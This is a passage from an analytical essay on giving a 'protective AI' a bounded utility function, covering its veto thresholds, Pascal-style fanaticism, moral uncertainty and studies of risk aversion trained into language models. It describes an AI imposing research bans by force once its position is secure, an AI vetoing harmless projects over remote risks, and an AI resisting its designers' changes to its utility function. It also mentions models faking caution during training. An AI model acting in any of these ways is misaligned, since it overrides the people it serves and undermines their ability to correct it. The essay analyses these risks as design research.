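This reply depends on failure being possible and having serious consequences. Bostrom qualifies his own argument about resources in a similar way. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or competes with others of similar power. He expects an agent with that technology and no comparable rivals to expand, even if its concerns are narrow. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos to build better defences for it, and might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. Such a superintelligence would closely resemble a protective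 AI.

Suppose the AI sees a one in a million chance that the great future will fail, and could halve this chance by permanently banning all dangerous research. If people can resist, and the struggle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction, the AI leaves them alone. But an AI that already controls the means of enforcement might put the chance of a disastrous struggle at one in a billion. It would then impose the ban, even if the ban reduced the future from 10^30 good lives to 10^17. The reply therefore holds only while using force is more dangerous than the risk it would remove. It fails once the AI's position is secure, because a veto that nobody can challenge takes little effort, is almost certain to work, and needs no grand plan.

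The *Superintelligence 12* guide also lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve among the things that make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive. An AI that cared only about making a million paperclips today would have no reason to keep counting them tomorrow. Protection has no such deadline, and if the AI's utility ignored welfare after a certain date, it would stop checking then but would also ignore any later catastrophe.

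### Indifference and gambling near the floor

Below zero, the example function curves the other way, and the AI becomes risk seeking instead of cautious. Beckstead and Thomas note that extreme risk seeking about very bad outcomes is one explanation for negative timidity.

Suppose the world already contains the equivalent of a trillion lives of suffering, which puts bounded utility at −0.99. A project would restore the world to ten billion good lives if it worked, but would increase the suffering to the equivalent of 10^30 lives if it failed. The linear AI vetoes the project if the chance of failure is above about 10^−18. The bounded AI permits it unless that chance is above 99.3%, because success would raise utility by about 1.49 and failure could lower it by only 0.01.

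This willingness to gamble depends on how much the project promises. The AI lets through desperate projects that might put everything right at once. But in the same world, if a project would add only a million good lives and might increase the suffering to 10^30 lives, the AI would reject any risk of this above about one in a million.

The AI is extremely cautious near the ceiling only if it is extremely confident of a good future, but moderate pessimism is enough to make it gamble in this way. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance of a future with a trillion lives of suffering and a 10% chance that the world will stay at ten billion good lives. A project would secure the good outcome if it worked and cause 10^30 lives of suffering if it failed. The AI will accept an 89% chance of failure. If the two futures are equally likely, it will accept nearly 50%, while the linear AI will still accept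 only about 5 × 10^−19. Someone who wanted approval for a reckless project could get it by convincing the AI that the future would probably be terrible anyway.

The AI also has little reason to stop a catastrophe from growing. An increase from 10^20 to 10^30 lives of suffering lowers utility by 10^−10, which is as much as four good lives add to the present world. Suppose the AI thinks two situations are equally likely, one in which the world is as it is now and one in which it contains 10^20 lives of suffering. If the AI must choose between a step that would add five good lives in the first situation and a step that would prevent the suffering from growing to 10^30 lives in the second, it chooses to add the five good lives.

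Donald Hobson objected that an AI trained on Arbital's single label for death and anything worse would treat the two as equally bad. The problem also arises for individuals. If a severely ill patient begged to die, the AI would refuse, because there is always some chance that the patient will enjoy life again and the label counts nothing as worse than death.

Hobson objects to the shared label, not to bounded utility in general. The example function, whose floor lies well below extinction, avoids both of his cases as he states them. One patient's suffering changes total welfare only a tiny amount, and the curve is almost straight over that range, so the AI would weigh the probable suffering against the possible recovery in the ordinary way. His objection applies further down the curve, where the AI is nearly indifferent between 10^20 and 10^30 lives of suffering.

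Hobson adds that how serious the problem is depends on how likely such choices are to arise. They should be rare for a protective AI that people build in good times and that works as intended. But an AI that people turned to only after a disaster had begun would face them regularly. Its decisions would then depend on the part of the curve where it is most willing to gamble, just when people were likely to propose desperate remedies and need someone to refuse the worst of them.

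## Where the bound should be placed

How often a protective AI forbids harmless projects near its ceiling, or gambles near its floor, depends on where its designers put the two bounds. In the smooth example function, the scale K sets both the steepness of the curve and the point where it flattens, so the effect of the bound's position is hard to isolate. A straight line with two flat ends shows this effect more clearly.

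Suppose that every good life counts equally until welfare falls D lives below its present level or rises C lives above it. Beyond those points utility stops changing. (The values of D and C are invented, like the other figures in the example, and the thresholds follow from them by arithmetic.) For a loss smaller than D, the veto threshold is the linear one, b/(b + L). The AI counts any larger loss as exactly D lives, so the threshold is then

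p* = b/(b + D).

The ceiling also determines when the AI vetoes a project that could cost us a very good future. Suppose a project is certain to add b lives but would eliminate a chance q of a future far above the ceiling. The AI counts that future as C extra lives, the most the ceiling allows, so it vetoes the project when q is above b/C.

*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* proposes several smoother functions with two bounds for economists to use, partly because the fat-tailed probability distributions popular in climate models can give infinite expected utility when utility has no bound. But the straight line is enough to show what designers have to choose.

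### A floor that is too far away

| Distance to the floor, D | p* for b = one million lives | p* for b = one life |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^−4 | 10^−10 |
| 10^15 | 10^−9 | 10^−15 |
| 10^30 | 10^−24 | 10^−30 |

The bottom row shows the thresholds that linear utility gives for a loss of 10^30 lives. An AI with its utility floor at that loss has a bounded utility function, so a story about a loss of 10^300 lives cannot lower its threshold any further. But for every catastrophe smaller than 10^30 lives, it vetoes exactly what an AI with no floor would veto.

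Kosonen makes a similar point with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a series of tosses of a biased coin. Each time the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years. If it ever lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. The chance of at least one heads in 20 million tosses is 1 in a googolplex, a number with more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Pascal accepts because the expected number of happy planets is a thousand. Kosonen notes that Satan could succeed even if Pascal's utility function were bounded, as long as its upper bound was very high and its lower bound very low. Baker (2024) likewise says in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that a bound protects an agent from Pascal's mugger only if it is low enough.

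When the floor is far away, the AI blocks small benefits first, because p* is proportional to b. Most of what people do with their freedom is worth far less than a life. If a good life lasts eighty years, one pleasant day is about 1/30,000 of it. With D at 10^15, the AI would stop someone from spending that day on amateur chemistry if the hobby added more than a 3 × 10^−20 chance of a vast catastrophe. It would approve a power grid worth a billion lives at a risk tens of trillions of times greater, almost one in a million. Even if freedom were worth a thousand times the pleasure it brings, the threshold for the hobby would rise only to about 3 × 10^−17.

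The AI could judge a general policy of allowing hobbies instead of judging each hobbyist, but this makes a veto less likely only if the hobbies share a single hidden danger. The benefits then add up (ten billion pleasant days are worth about 340,000 lives) while the risk stays the same. If each person adds a separate risk, the risks grow as fast as the benefits and the threshold per person hardly changes.

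### A floor that is too close

Moving the floor closer makes the AI more permissive, but also indifferent to how much worse an outcome gets beyond the floor. The smooth example function gave vast catastrophes nearly the same utility, and the straight line gives them exactly the same utility once they lie below the floor. In one of Kosonen's examples, such an AI would accept a far larger number of unhappy lives if a coin landed heads in return for one extra lollipop if it landed tails.

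Economists have met both problems in the cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. Buchholz and Schymura (2012) argue in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks* that, with a plausible level of risk aversion, even a catastrophe of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation of a project, which they call the tyranny of catastrophic risk. With low risk aversion, the catastrophe's effect on the evaluation vanishes as its probability goes to zero. They call this negligence and also find it ethically unacceptable. An AI with a floor is always negligent in roughly this sense, because the effect of even the largest loss vanishes along with its probability. Designers who want a floor therefore have to decide how much negligence they can accept.

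### Three aims that conflict

The designers might reasonably want an AI that does all of the following:

1. It never vetoes a project over a catastrophe with a probability below p₀.
2. It weighs catastrophes in proportion to their size, up to a loss of M lives.
3. It extends the first guarantee to projects with benefits as small as b.

The second aim requires a floor at least M lives below the present. The first and third require b/(b + D) to be at least p₀, which means that D can be no more than about b/p₀. Both conditions can hold only if M is no more than about b/p₀, or in other words if

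b ≥ p₀ × M, approximately.

If p₀ is one in a billion and M is 10^10, enough to cover the deaths of everyone now alive, the guarantee can cover projects worth as little as about ten lives. If the designers also want to weigh the loss of many future generations and set M at 10^16, the guarantee covers only projects worth at least about ten million lives. The AI will veto some smaller projects over risks that its designers wanted it to ignore.

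Philosophers who would ignore small probabilities altogether have suggested several values that could serve as p₀. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) lists 1 in 10,000 from Buffon in 1777, 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet in 1785 and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Bradley Monton in 2019. The table gives the smallest benefit that each value would protect.

| p₀ | Smallest b if M = 10^10 | Smallest b if M = 10^16 |
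|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 1 million lives | 10^12 lives |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | about 69,000 lives | about 7 × 10^10 lives |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 lives | 10 million lives |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | about 3.5 hours of one life | 5 lives |

With Monton's figure and a floor at 10^10, the AI could leave an afternoon's hobby alone unless the risk exceeded 1 in 2 quadrillion. With Buffon's figure, the guarantee would cover the running example but nothing smaller.

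Designers can soften the conflict by letting disutility grow more slowly than lives lost for the very largest losses. Suppose that losses count in full up to 10^10 lives, and that every tenfold increase after that adds as much disutility as the first 10^10 lives did, until the floor at 10^30. The largest loss then counts as 2.1 × 10^11 lives. With p₀ at one in a billion, the smallest protected project is worth about 210 lives, compared with 10^21 if disutility stays proportional to lives lost all the way to the floor. The AI still treats the larger of two catastrophes above the floor as worse, but it considers a loss of 10^30 lives only 21 times as bad as a loss of 10^10. It would accept a 1% chance of the larger loss to avoid a 22% chance of the smaller, which is the kind of trade that critics of timidity about losses find hardest to accept.

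### Risks that add up over many decisions

A threshold that looks paranoid for a single project can be sensible for an AI that judges millions of them. If it permits a million projects, each with an independent one in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

In the standing example with D at 10^10, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, so the AI would permit all of these projects. If a catastrophe would mean the loss of 10^10 lives, a defender could point out that the projects might gain 10^12 lives in total. If it would mean the loss of 10^16, the AI has counted each possible loss at a millionth of its size, and has accepted a 63% chance of losing 10^16 lives in return for at most 10^12. With D at 10^16, the threshold would be 10^−10, and a million projects just below it would have a combined risk of only about 1 in 10,000.

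To keep the total risk below R over N independent decisions, the AI needs a threshold p₀ of about R/N for each decision. For a total risk of 1% over a billion decisions, that is 10^−11. Designers should therefore choose a smaller p₀ for an AI that will rule on more projects. A smaller p₀ also eases the conflict between the three aims, because the smallest protected benefit is p₀ × M. With p₀ at 10^−11 and M at 10^10, that benefit is a tenth of a life.

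The accumulation of small risks doesn't justify a floor at 10^30, however. Projects that each carry a risk of 10^−24 would reach a total risk of 1% only after about 10^22 approvals. If ten billion people each proposed one such project every second, reaching that number would take about 30,000 years.

### A civilisation that outgrows its bound

Any fixed ceiling may eventually be too low. If the designers set it at 10^13 total lives, the straight-line AI values each additional life in full until the civilisation reaches that number, and not at all afterwards. Its veto threshold is then zero, so it blocks every project that carries any risk. An AI with the smooth example function becomes stricter more gradually but ends up about as strict.

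When the AI's utility is close to its upper bound, it may also prefer a small benefit in a very unlikely world to a vast one in the likely world, as in the story of the utopia and its historians. Barrett calls this kind of preference worse than fanatical.

Two of Barrett's cases suggest that the trouble comes from the distance to the bound. In both cases, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research that might produce 10^27 lives. Barrett thinks the donor should fund the research if it has a 90% chance of success, but not if the chance is 10^−18. He objects that a bounded utility function cannot guarantee the first verdict, since that depends on how close the world already is to the bound. The straight-line function gives both verdicts as long as the bound is between about 1,100 and 10^21 lives above the present. That range is wide, but a growing civilisation will use up the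 room below any fixed bound.

The designers could raise the ceiling as civilisation grows, but the AI's choices at different times would then conflict. Suppose there are 10^12 good lives, the ceiling is at 10^13, and civilisation is certain to reach that total within a century. Someone will then propose an expansion with a 50% chance of reaching 10^15 lives and a 50% chance of killing everyone. By its present standards, the AI should veto the expansion, which offers no gain above the ceiling and could lose everything. If the designers have raised the ceiling to 10^15 by then, the AI will approve the expansion, because half of 10^15 is fifty times 10^13. Today's AI can foresee this, so it has reason to veto the human project of raising the ceiling. By its present utility function, the change would lose 5 × 10^12 lives in expectation, and the AI would give up almost that many to prevent it.

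A floor that moves with the present causes a different inconsistency. Suppose D is fixed at 10^10 and 10^13 people are alive. The AI then counts the death of everyone as a thousandth of its real size. It also counts the loss of 10^12 lives as only 10^10 if they are lost all at once, but in full if they are lost in a hundred steps of 10^10, because the floor moves down after each step.

Barrett describes a similar trap for an agent that ignores small probabilities of making a difference and measures each difference from its latest position. The agent starts with a guaranteed million dollars and ignores probabilities of up to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of losing the million in return for a sure $50. It then treats this new position as its starting point, so it accepts another 5% chance for another $50. It now has a 10% chance of losing the million, which it would not have ignored in a single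 exchange. Barrett notes that bounded utility can avoid inconsistencies of this kind. But it can do so only while the function stays fixed, so designers who keep moving the bounds give up one of the main advantages of having them.

A fixed ceiling so high that civilisation could never reach it would avoid both problems. But with C at 10^30, the AI would veto a project worth a million lives unless its chance of preventing a vast future were below 10^−24, so remote possibilities would again determine the veto.

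### Uncertainty about the right bound

Designers who cannot settle on one position might let the AI divide its confidence among several. Baker examines the best-known rule for such cases, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, which treats uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reason to choose an option. In Baker's example, an agent has one third of its confidence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and can lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness. Honesty scores 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian view, while lying scores −100 and 2. The weighted average is 4 for honesty and −32 for lying, so the agent follows the less probable theory and tells the truth, because the stakes are higher on the Kantian view.

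The same thing happens with floors. Suppose the AI has 99% confidence that D should be 10^12 and 1% confidence that it should be 10^30. The simplest way to combine the two functions is to let one life near the present count equally in both. A vast catastrophe then counts as

0.99 × 10^12 + 0.01 × 10^30 ≈ 10^28 lives,

and the veto threshold for the standing project is about 10^−22. If the AI were certain of the nearer floor, the threshold would be 10^−6. The 1% doubt makes it stricter by a factor of 10^16. To stop the distant floor from dominating, the AI's confidence in it would have to fall below about 10^−18.

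The alternative is normalisation, which rescales the functions before combining them. If both run from zero at the floor to one at the present level, the project's million lives add 10^−6 to the first function and 10^−24 to the second, while a vast catastrophe lowers each function by one. The combined threshold is about 10^−6, and the distant floor has almost no influence on it.

The threshold changes little when the AI's confidence shifts from one floor to the other. If the AI is 99% confident in the distant floor, the threshold is still about 10^−8, although that floor alone would give 10^−24. Rescaling has made each life count 10^18 times less on the function with the greater stakes, so the nearer floor largely determines the threshold even when the AI thinks that floor is probably wrong. Baker raises a similar objection to statistical normalisation in general, that it avoids fanaticism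 but makes decisions insensitive to how much is at stake.

### Can a little confidence in fanaticism take over?

So far both candidate functions have had a floor. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that gives some credence to a theory with no bound at all, and argue that this agent must be fanatical however small the credence is. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each theory in which the agent has any credence ranks simple gambles by expected utility, using its own utility function.
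2. The agent's own preferences also rank simple gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If every one of the theories says that A is at least as good as B, the agent does not prefer B. If, in addition, at least one theory says that A is better, the agent prefers A.

The last premise has the same form as the Pareto principle for people, with theories in place of individuals. Harsanyi's theorem, which the bounded AI escapes when its subjects are people, therefore applies to the theories. Up to a choice of zero point, the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs,

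u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. If one of the functions in the sum is unbounded, so is the total, and an expected-utility maximiser with an unbounded function is fanatical.

The argument does not depend on how large the weights are or on how we compare units between theories. It is therefore stronger than the calculation with a shared unit, and a fixed rescaling does not avoid it. If the linear theory has a weight of 10^−20, a loss of 10^50 lives still counts as 10^30, so a small weight only raises the loss that someone must claim to obtain a veto.

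Beckstead and Thomas show that, with a few further assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff, and they say that negatively reckless agents face similar problems. A protective AI with a little credence in the linear theory might therefore block every finite benefit to reduce the chance of endless suffering. The same reasoning could also count against a veto if blocking a project made endless suffering slightly more likely.

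The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) reaches a similar conclusion less formally in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. The argument supposes that value is as likely as not to be bounded. Getting 10 billion units of value if it is unbounded seems better than getting 50,000 units if it is bounded, and a minute chance of infinite value if it is unbounded seems better still. By transitivity, the minute chance of infinite value beats the 50,000 units. A commenter objects that this assumes a common scale for value under both theories. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs only some outcomes under one theory to be clearly better than some outcomes under the other. But this is still a comparison between theories, and normalisation can reverse it. Beckstead and Thomas's version avoids this difficulty because it relies only on cases where the theories agree.

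They note that the third premise is most plausible when uncertainty about the facts is independent of uncertainty about the theories. They also assume that all the theories agree that a bigger payoff is better, because otherwise two unbounded theories might cancel out in exceptional cases. Neither qualification weakens their argument much in the case of a veto, since every theory in the example agrees that losing more good lives is worse.

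The agent would escape only if it could rule out unbounded theories with certainty. Baker considers the argument that no moral theory can be unbounded because no rational person's utility function is. He replies that it seems rational to value each happy day of life equally, however many there are, and to take risks with them accordingly. Even someone who doubts this cannot be certain that it is wrong, so the argument does not give the agent the certainty it needs.

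### Ways out of the argument

Beckstead and Thomas regard their result as a possible objection to using expected utility theory for this kind of uncertainty. They mention My Favourite Theory as one alternative, on which the agent follows the theory it has the most credence in. An AI that was 99% confident in the nearer floor would then have a threshold of 10^−6, and its remaining doubts would have no effect.

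The drawback appears when the AI makes a series of decisions. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the rule sometimes prescribes choices that, taken together, are worse in expected value than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent has any credence in. This could easily happen to a protective AI if new arguments moved its credence in the nearer floor from 51% to 49%:

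- **Before the change**, it permits a project worth a million lives with a 10^−8 chance of a vast catastrophe. On the near-floor theory the project is worth almost a million lives, but on the far-floor theory its expected cost is 10^22.
- **After the change**, it vetoes a project worth 100 million lives with a 10^−21 chance of a vast catastrophe. On the far-floor theory this avoids a net expected loss of 900 million lives, but on the near-floor theory it wastes almost 100 million.

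Vetoing the first project and permitting the second would have been better on both theories. The gain from switching would be about 99 million lives on the near-floor theory and about 10^22 on the far-floor theory. Gustafsson finds that the problem also affects variance normalisation, which rescales theories so that their values are equally spread out, and other methods that avoid comparing value between theories.

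In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins argues that extreme moral theories swamp moderate ones because values are taken directly from each theory. He proposes asking instead how much the agent would desire an option if the theory were true. If an AI's desires had a limit whichever theory it supposed true, it could take the linear theory seriously without becoming fanatical. But its combined preferences would no longer be a weighted sum of the theories' own utility functions, so if it still maximised expected utility, it would sometimes choose one option over another that every theory ranked higher.

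Normative externalists, as Beckstead and Thomas describe them, think there may be no interesting rules about how an agent's preferences should reflect its uncertainty about what is valuable. Designers could apply this view by giving the AI a single utility function and no doubts about where the floor belongs. The AI would not then become fanatical through a small credence in the linear theory. But the designers would still have their own doubts, and would have to choose D without an agreed method for weighing them.

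## Whether a trained AI would acquire the bound and keep it

So far, the designers have chosen the AI's utility function directly. Present-day developers instead train a language model on text and then reinforce the behaviour they want, and the finished system contains no written utility function for them to cap. A bound would have to appear as a pattern in the AI's choices. Once a possible loss passed some size, making it larger would no longer change the verdict. No finite number of choices could prove that the pattern holds everywhere, since an AI that treats losses of 10^20 and 10^30 lives alike might still decide differently at 10^40.

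Forethought's plan for making AIs risk-averse about money is the closest thing to a method for training an AI to have a bounded utility function. The plan's target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so even if it fully succeeded, the AI's utility would be bounded above but not below.

### Lotteries and payments during training

Some of the methods in the plan are standard, such as describing the AI as risk-averse in the document that sets out its intended character, or training it on hypothetical gambles. The more ambitious methods involve paying the AI real money, which it can spend as it likes, subject to some safety vetting. Forethought advises against fake offers because future AIs will probably be able to recognise them.

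In resource lottery training, developers offer the AI a choice such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10. They train it to choose the option with the higher expected utility under the target utility function, then run the lottery if it chose one and pay out any winnings. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the even chance of $10 is worth about $4.88 for certain, so the AI should gamble. An even chance of $100 is worth only about $38, so it should take a certain $40 instead. Examples at different stakes therefore teach a degree of caution rather than a dislike of all gambles. But the method works only where developers know what probabilities the AI assigns, and an AI that is cautious at a roulette table may not be cautious when it has to estimate the odds. Most training must also go to other skills, and that training could teach a different attitude to risk.

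Payment-augmented reinforcement learning is meant to avoid both problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers give the AI numerical rewards for doing well. Here they keep those rewards and also pay the AI after each step, choosing the payment so that its utility rises in proportion to the reward. Let A be the AI's wealth before the step, r the reward, P the payment and β a positive constant. If we leave out discounting, the condition is

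u(A + P) − u(A) = βr.

When we add up all the steps, the intermediate terms cancel. The AI's final utility is its starting utility plus β times its total reward, which is called the return. Expected utility and expected return therefore rank all the AI's possible policies in the same order, so training for reward also trains the intended attitude to risk. For CARA, solving for the payment gives

P = (1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − βr·e^(αA))].

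Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.01, β is 0.5 and the AI starts with no money. A reward of 1 earns it $69.31. It can either take a certain reward of 0.55, which pays $32.16, or gamble on an even chance of a reward of 1 or 0. The gamble pays $34.66 on average, so an AI that wanted the most money on average would take it. But the gamble's expected reward is only 0.5, so training would push the AI towards the safe option.

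The ceiling limits what developers can pay. After one reward of 1, the AI's utility is 0.5, and a second would have to raise it to 1, which no finite payment can do. Developers therefore have to cap rewards and wealth and keep β small. They also need tasks with more than two possible returns, because if an AI can only succeed or fail, the policy most likely to succeed is best whatever the AI's attitude to risk. One of Forethought's solutions is to let the AI bet on its own success.

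Developers could put a function with both bounds into the same condition, but they would need to know how rich the AI thinks it is. Under w/(K + |w|), a mistake about the AI's starting wealth can change its ranking of policies, just as background welfare can change a veto. Under CARA, the ranking stays the same because the mistake multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor.

Developers also cannot offer an AI good lives as payment, so they would have to train its attitude to money and hope that this carried over to lives. Forethought gives a reason to expect some carry-over. If a dollar always buys one paperclip, an AI that understands this cannot rationally be cautious about dollars and risk-neutral about paperclips. This reasoning may not apply to lives, because an AI could value every life equally and still believe that the first million dollars spent on saving lives does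 far more good than the hundredth million. Such an AI would be cautious in every money lottery, but its vetoes could still be fanatical.

### Whether caution learned at low stakes carries over

An AI that already wanted vast resources might fake caution during training. Forethought thinks this is less likely if AIs become cautious before they understand their situation well enough to scheme, and it cites some evidence that they learn caution quickly. In a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, learned to choose cautiously between gambles after a single pass through 32 examples. The model also described itself as risk-averse.

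Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, examined whether risk aversion learned at low stakes holds when the stakes are enormous. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only on low-stakes gambles, then tested it on astronomical ones, where a safe option called "Cooperate" stood for accepting modest pay instead of rebelling. Before training, the model chose the safe option 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran to 39%. The effect also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families.

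Some caution carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging for the idea of a bound. But Zhang and colleagues do not consider it consistent enough for a reliable failsafe, and it would work even less well as a limit on vetoes. Suppose an AI ignored its bound in 30% of cases, and a project's opponents told it ten separate stories about astronomical losses. If its lapses were independent, there would be a 97% chance that it ignored the bound for at least one story.

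The team also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of choosing between gambles. It rated properly risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. Identifying the right answer seems to be much easier for these models than producing it.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach caution as a trait. They gave short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent to a "teacher" copy of each model, then trained a "student" copy to imitate it on open-ended decisions. They saved menus of gambles with numerical probabilities for the test. When the team changed the test's format, the best students on the two Qwen models made the CARA choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One Gemma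 student was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference.

Caution about money carried over only weakly to lives saved and to money for another user, which is the more important result for a protective AI. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) similarly found that training models to seek risk changed their attitudes to financial risk more than their attitudes to risk in other areas of life. As a side effect, the character training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an undesirable trait in an AI meant to guard against distant catastrophes.

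### How models treat risk without this training

Without special effort from developers, recent models seem to be moving towards the linear rule. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller number, and measured how large the guaranteed amount had to be before each model chose it. For a gamble worth ten tokens on average, GPT-4.1 switched to the guaranteed amount at about 7.6 and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. They suggest that newer models more often simply calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with strong risk aversion in six of thirteen realistic scenarios.

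Other studies suggest that training matters more than any fixed temperament. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models tended to choose rationally and to ignore whether a question described outcomes as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to the wording. The paper identifies training in mathematical reasoning as a key factor in this difference. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse.

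None of this shows whether a model's utility has a ceiling. Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, with payoffs of half or one and a half times the average. Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. At $10 million, they valued the gamble at between 8% and 24% below its average. A logarithmic utility function, which has no ceiling, would give 13% at every scale. The example function, applied to the prize alone, would give anything from zero to 25%. Caution in this range is therefore compatible with both bounded and unbounded utility. To tell them apart, experimenters would need gambles with small probabilities of huge prizes, but every gamble in this study had even odds.

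When a scenario said that a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, rewording the question hardly changed the answers. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that some models treat such a threshold as a line they must not cross. This is worrying for vetoes, because an AI that treated catastrophe this way would veto a project over any chance of it, however small. A bound on its utility function would not prevent this, because the AI would not be weighing utilities.

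### Losses, lives and other people's projects

The experiments on trained caution include losses, but not in a way that would reveal a lower bound on the AI's utility. In one of the test questions that Dhoot and colleagues print, the AI has $70,000 in the bank. It can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and either way it loses all its money if the gamble fails. CARA favours the smaller prize because that gamble is less likely to fail, but so does the example function when applied to the change in wealth with K at $100. Both gambles risk the same loss, so the AI's choice between them cannot show whether its utility has a lower bound.

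A more useful test would keep the probability fixed and increase the loss. Suppose the project in the standing example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If 10^10 lives would be lost, an AI would permit the project under linear utility, CARA or the example function. At 10^12 lives, it would veto the project under linear utility or CARA, but under the example function it would permit the project at that loss and at every larger one. An AI that kept permitting the project as the loss rose to 10^30 lives would be acting as if its utility had a floor.

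Choosing for other people may also change a model's attitude to risk. Five of the nine models in Mikaelson and colleagues' main comparison chose differently depending on who would benefit, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of a gamble's average value when choosing for a person. But these models were trying to estimate what that person would want. A veto overrules people who have already decided to go ahead, and a gamble over tokens does not show how an AI would weigh their wishes.

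Forethought is fairly optimistic about training, partly because AIs with very different degrees of risk aversion would all accept an affordable wage. The target for a protective AI is much narrower because its veto threshold depends heavily on where the floor lies.

### The long run and many copies

Even if training succeeded, a capable AI might decide on reflection that the bound was a mistake. Forethought thinks that CARA would survive this reflection because it is a form of expected utility theory. A CARA agent is therefore immune to the usual money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. An agent with a fixed utility function that has both a ceiling and a floor is also immune.

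Long-run arguments, which Johanna Thoma, Hayden Wilkinson and others have discussed, also undermine some kinds of risk aversion. According to these arguments, an agent that would refuse a favourable gamble offered once should accept it if it will come up often enough. Good and bad luck tend to even out, so a cautious agent may prefer a policy of always gambling to one of always refusing.

Suppose an AI can repeatedly accept an even chance of adding nine billion good lives or losing five billion, and that the results are independent. (These figures are invented, like the calculations that follow.) Under CARA, each gamble multiplies the expected shortfall from the ceiling by the same factor. With α at 10^−10 per life, that factor is

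0.5 × e^(−0.9) + 0.5 × e^(0.5) ≈ 1.03.

Since the factor is greater than 1, each added gamble makes the series worse by the AI's utility function, so the AI refuses the series however long it is. Forethought credits this point to a 1963 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. This makes CARA stable, but it also means the AI would turn down a hundred of these gambles, which together would add 200 billion lives on average and have less than a 1 in 500 chance of leaving the world worse off.

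By contrast, an AI whose utility function has both bounds will accept a long enough package of any favourable gamble. Starting from ten billion lives, an AI with the example function refuses one of these gambles, or a package of two or three, but accepts a package of four. As the series gets longer, the chance that welfare ends up below any given level shrinks towards zero. The floor limits how much those outcomes can count, so expected utility approaches the ceiling.

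The long-run argument therefore changes what this AI does, but it gives the AI no reason to change its utility function, because accepting the package already has higher expected utility under that function than rejecting it. The argument also does not apply to extinction, because no later gambles would remain to offset the loss.

To test whether the long run could also bring back the extreme vetoes, we can take projects that each add a million lives and have an independent 10^−18 chance of destroying 10^30 lives. If the AI had to allow all of them or none, it would veto them only if there were more than about 3 × 10^17, when the total risk of catastrophe would be 25% and a veto would be reasonable. If it could stop partway, it would stop after about 70 billion projects, because the added lives would have brought welfare close to the ceiling.

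Many-copies arguments replace the series with many copies of the agent that each face the same choice. The copies might agree to be risk-neutral, or each might treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. CARA resists these arguments for the same reason, as long as the gambles are independent. Dhoot and colleagues tested their models on problems where an agent's choice is evidence about other things. After character training, all four models agreed somewhat less with the theory that tells agents to act on such evidence. The researchers think this shift is good for risk aversion, because an agent that reasons about its copies may move towards risk neutrality.

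The copies are a problem for an AI with both bounds even if it ignores their choices. Suppose each copy protects a world of ten billion good lives. Those lives count as background welfare, and about seven million such worlds bring the total so close to the ceiling that the AI vetoes the project with a 10^−18 risk.

### Whether reasoning would wear the bound away

These arguments assume an AI that already has a definite utility function and is deciding whether to keep it. A trained language model has a looser set of habits, and it might not notice when it accepted an argument that conflicted with them. It could easily start from the principle that every life matters equally and conclude that it should maximise the expected number of lives. It would then stop applying the bound without ever choosing to give it up.

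There is some evidence that reasoning has this effect. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models were closer to risk neutrality when asked to explain their thinking than when they answered directly. The gambles were simple, with even odds, so the models may just have made fewer mistakes when they explained their thinking. Still, a protective AI would presumably think hard before every veto, so caution found only in its quick answers would be of little use.

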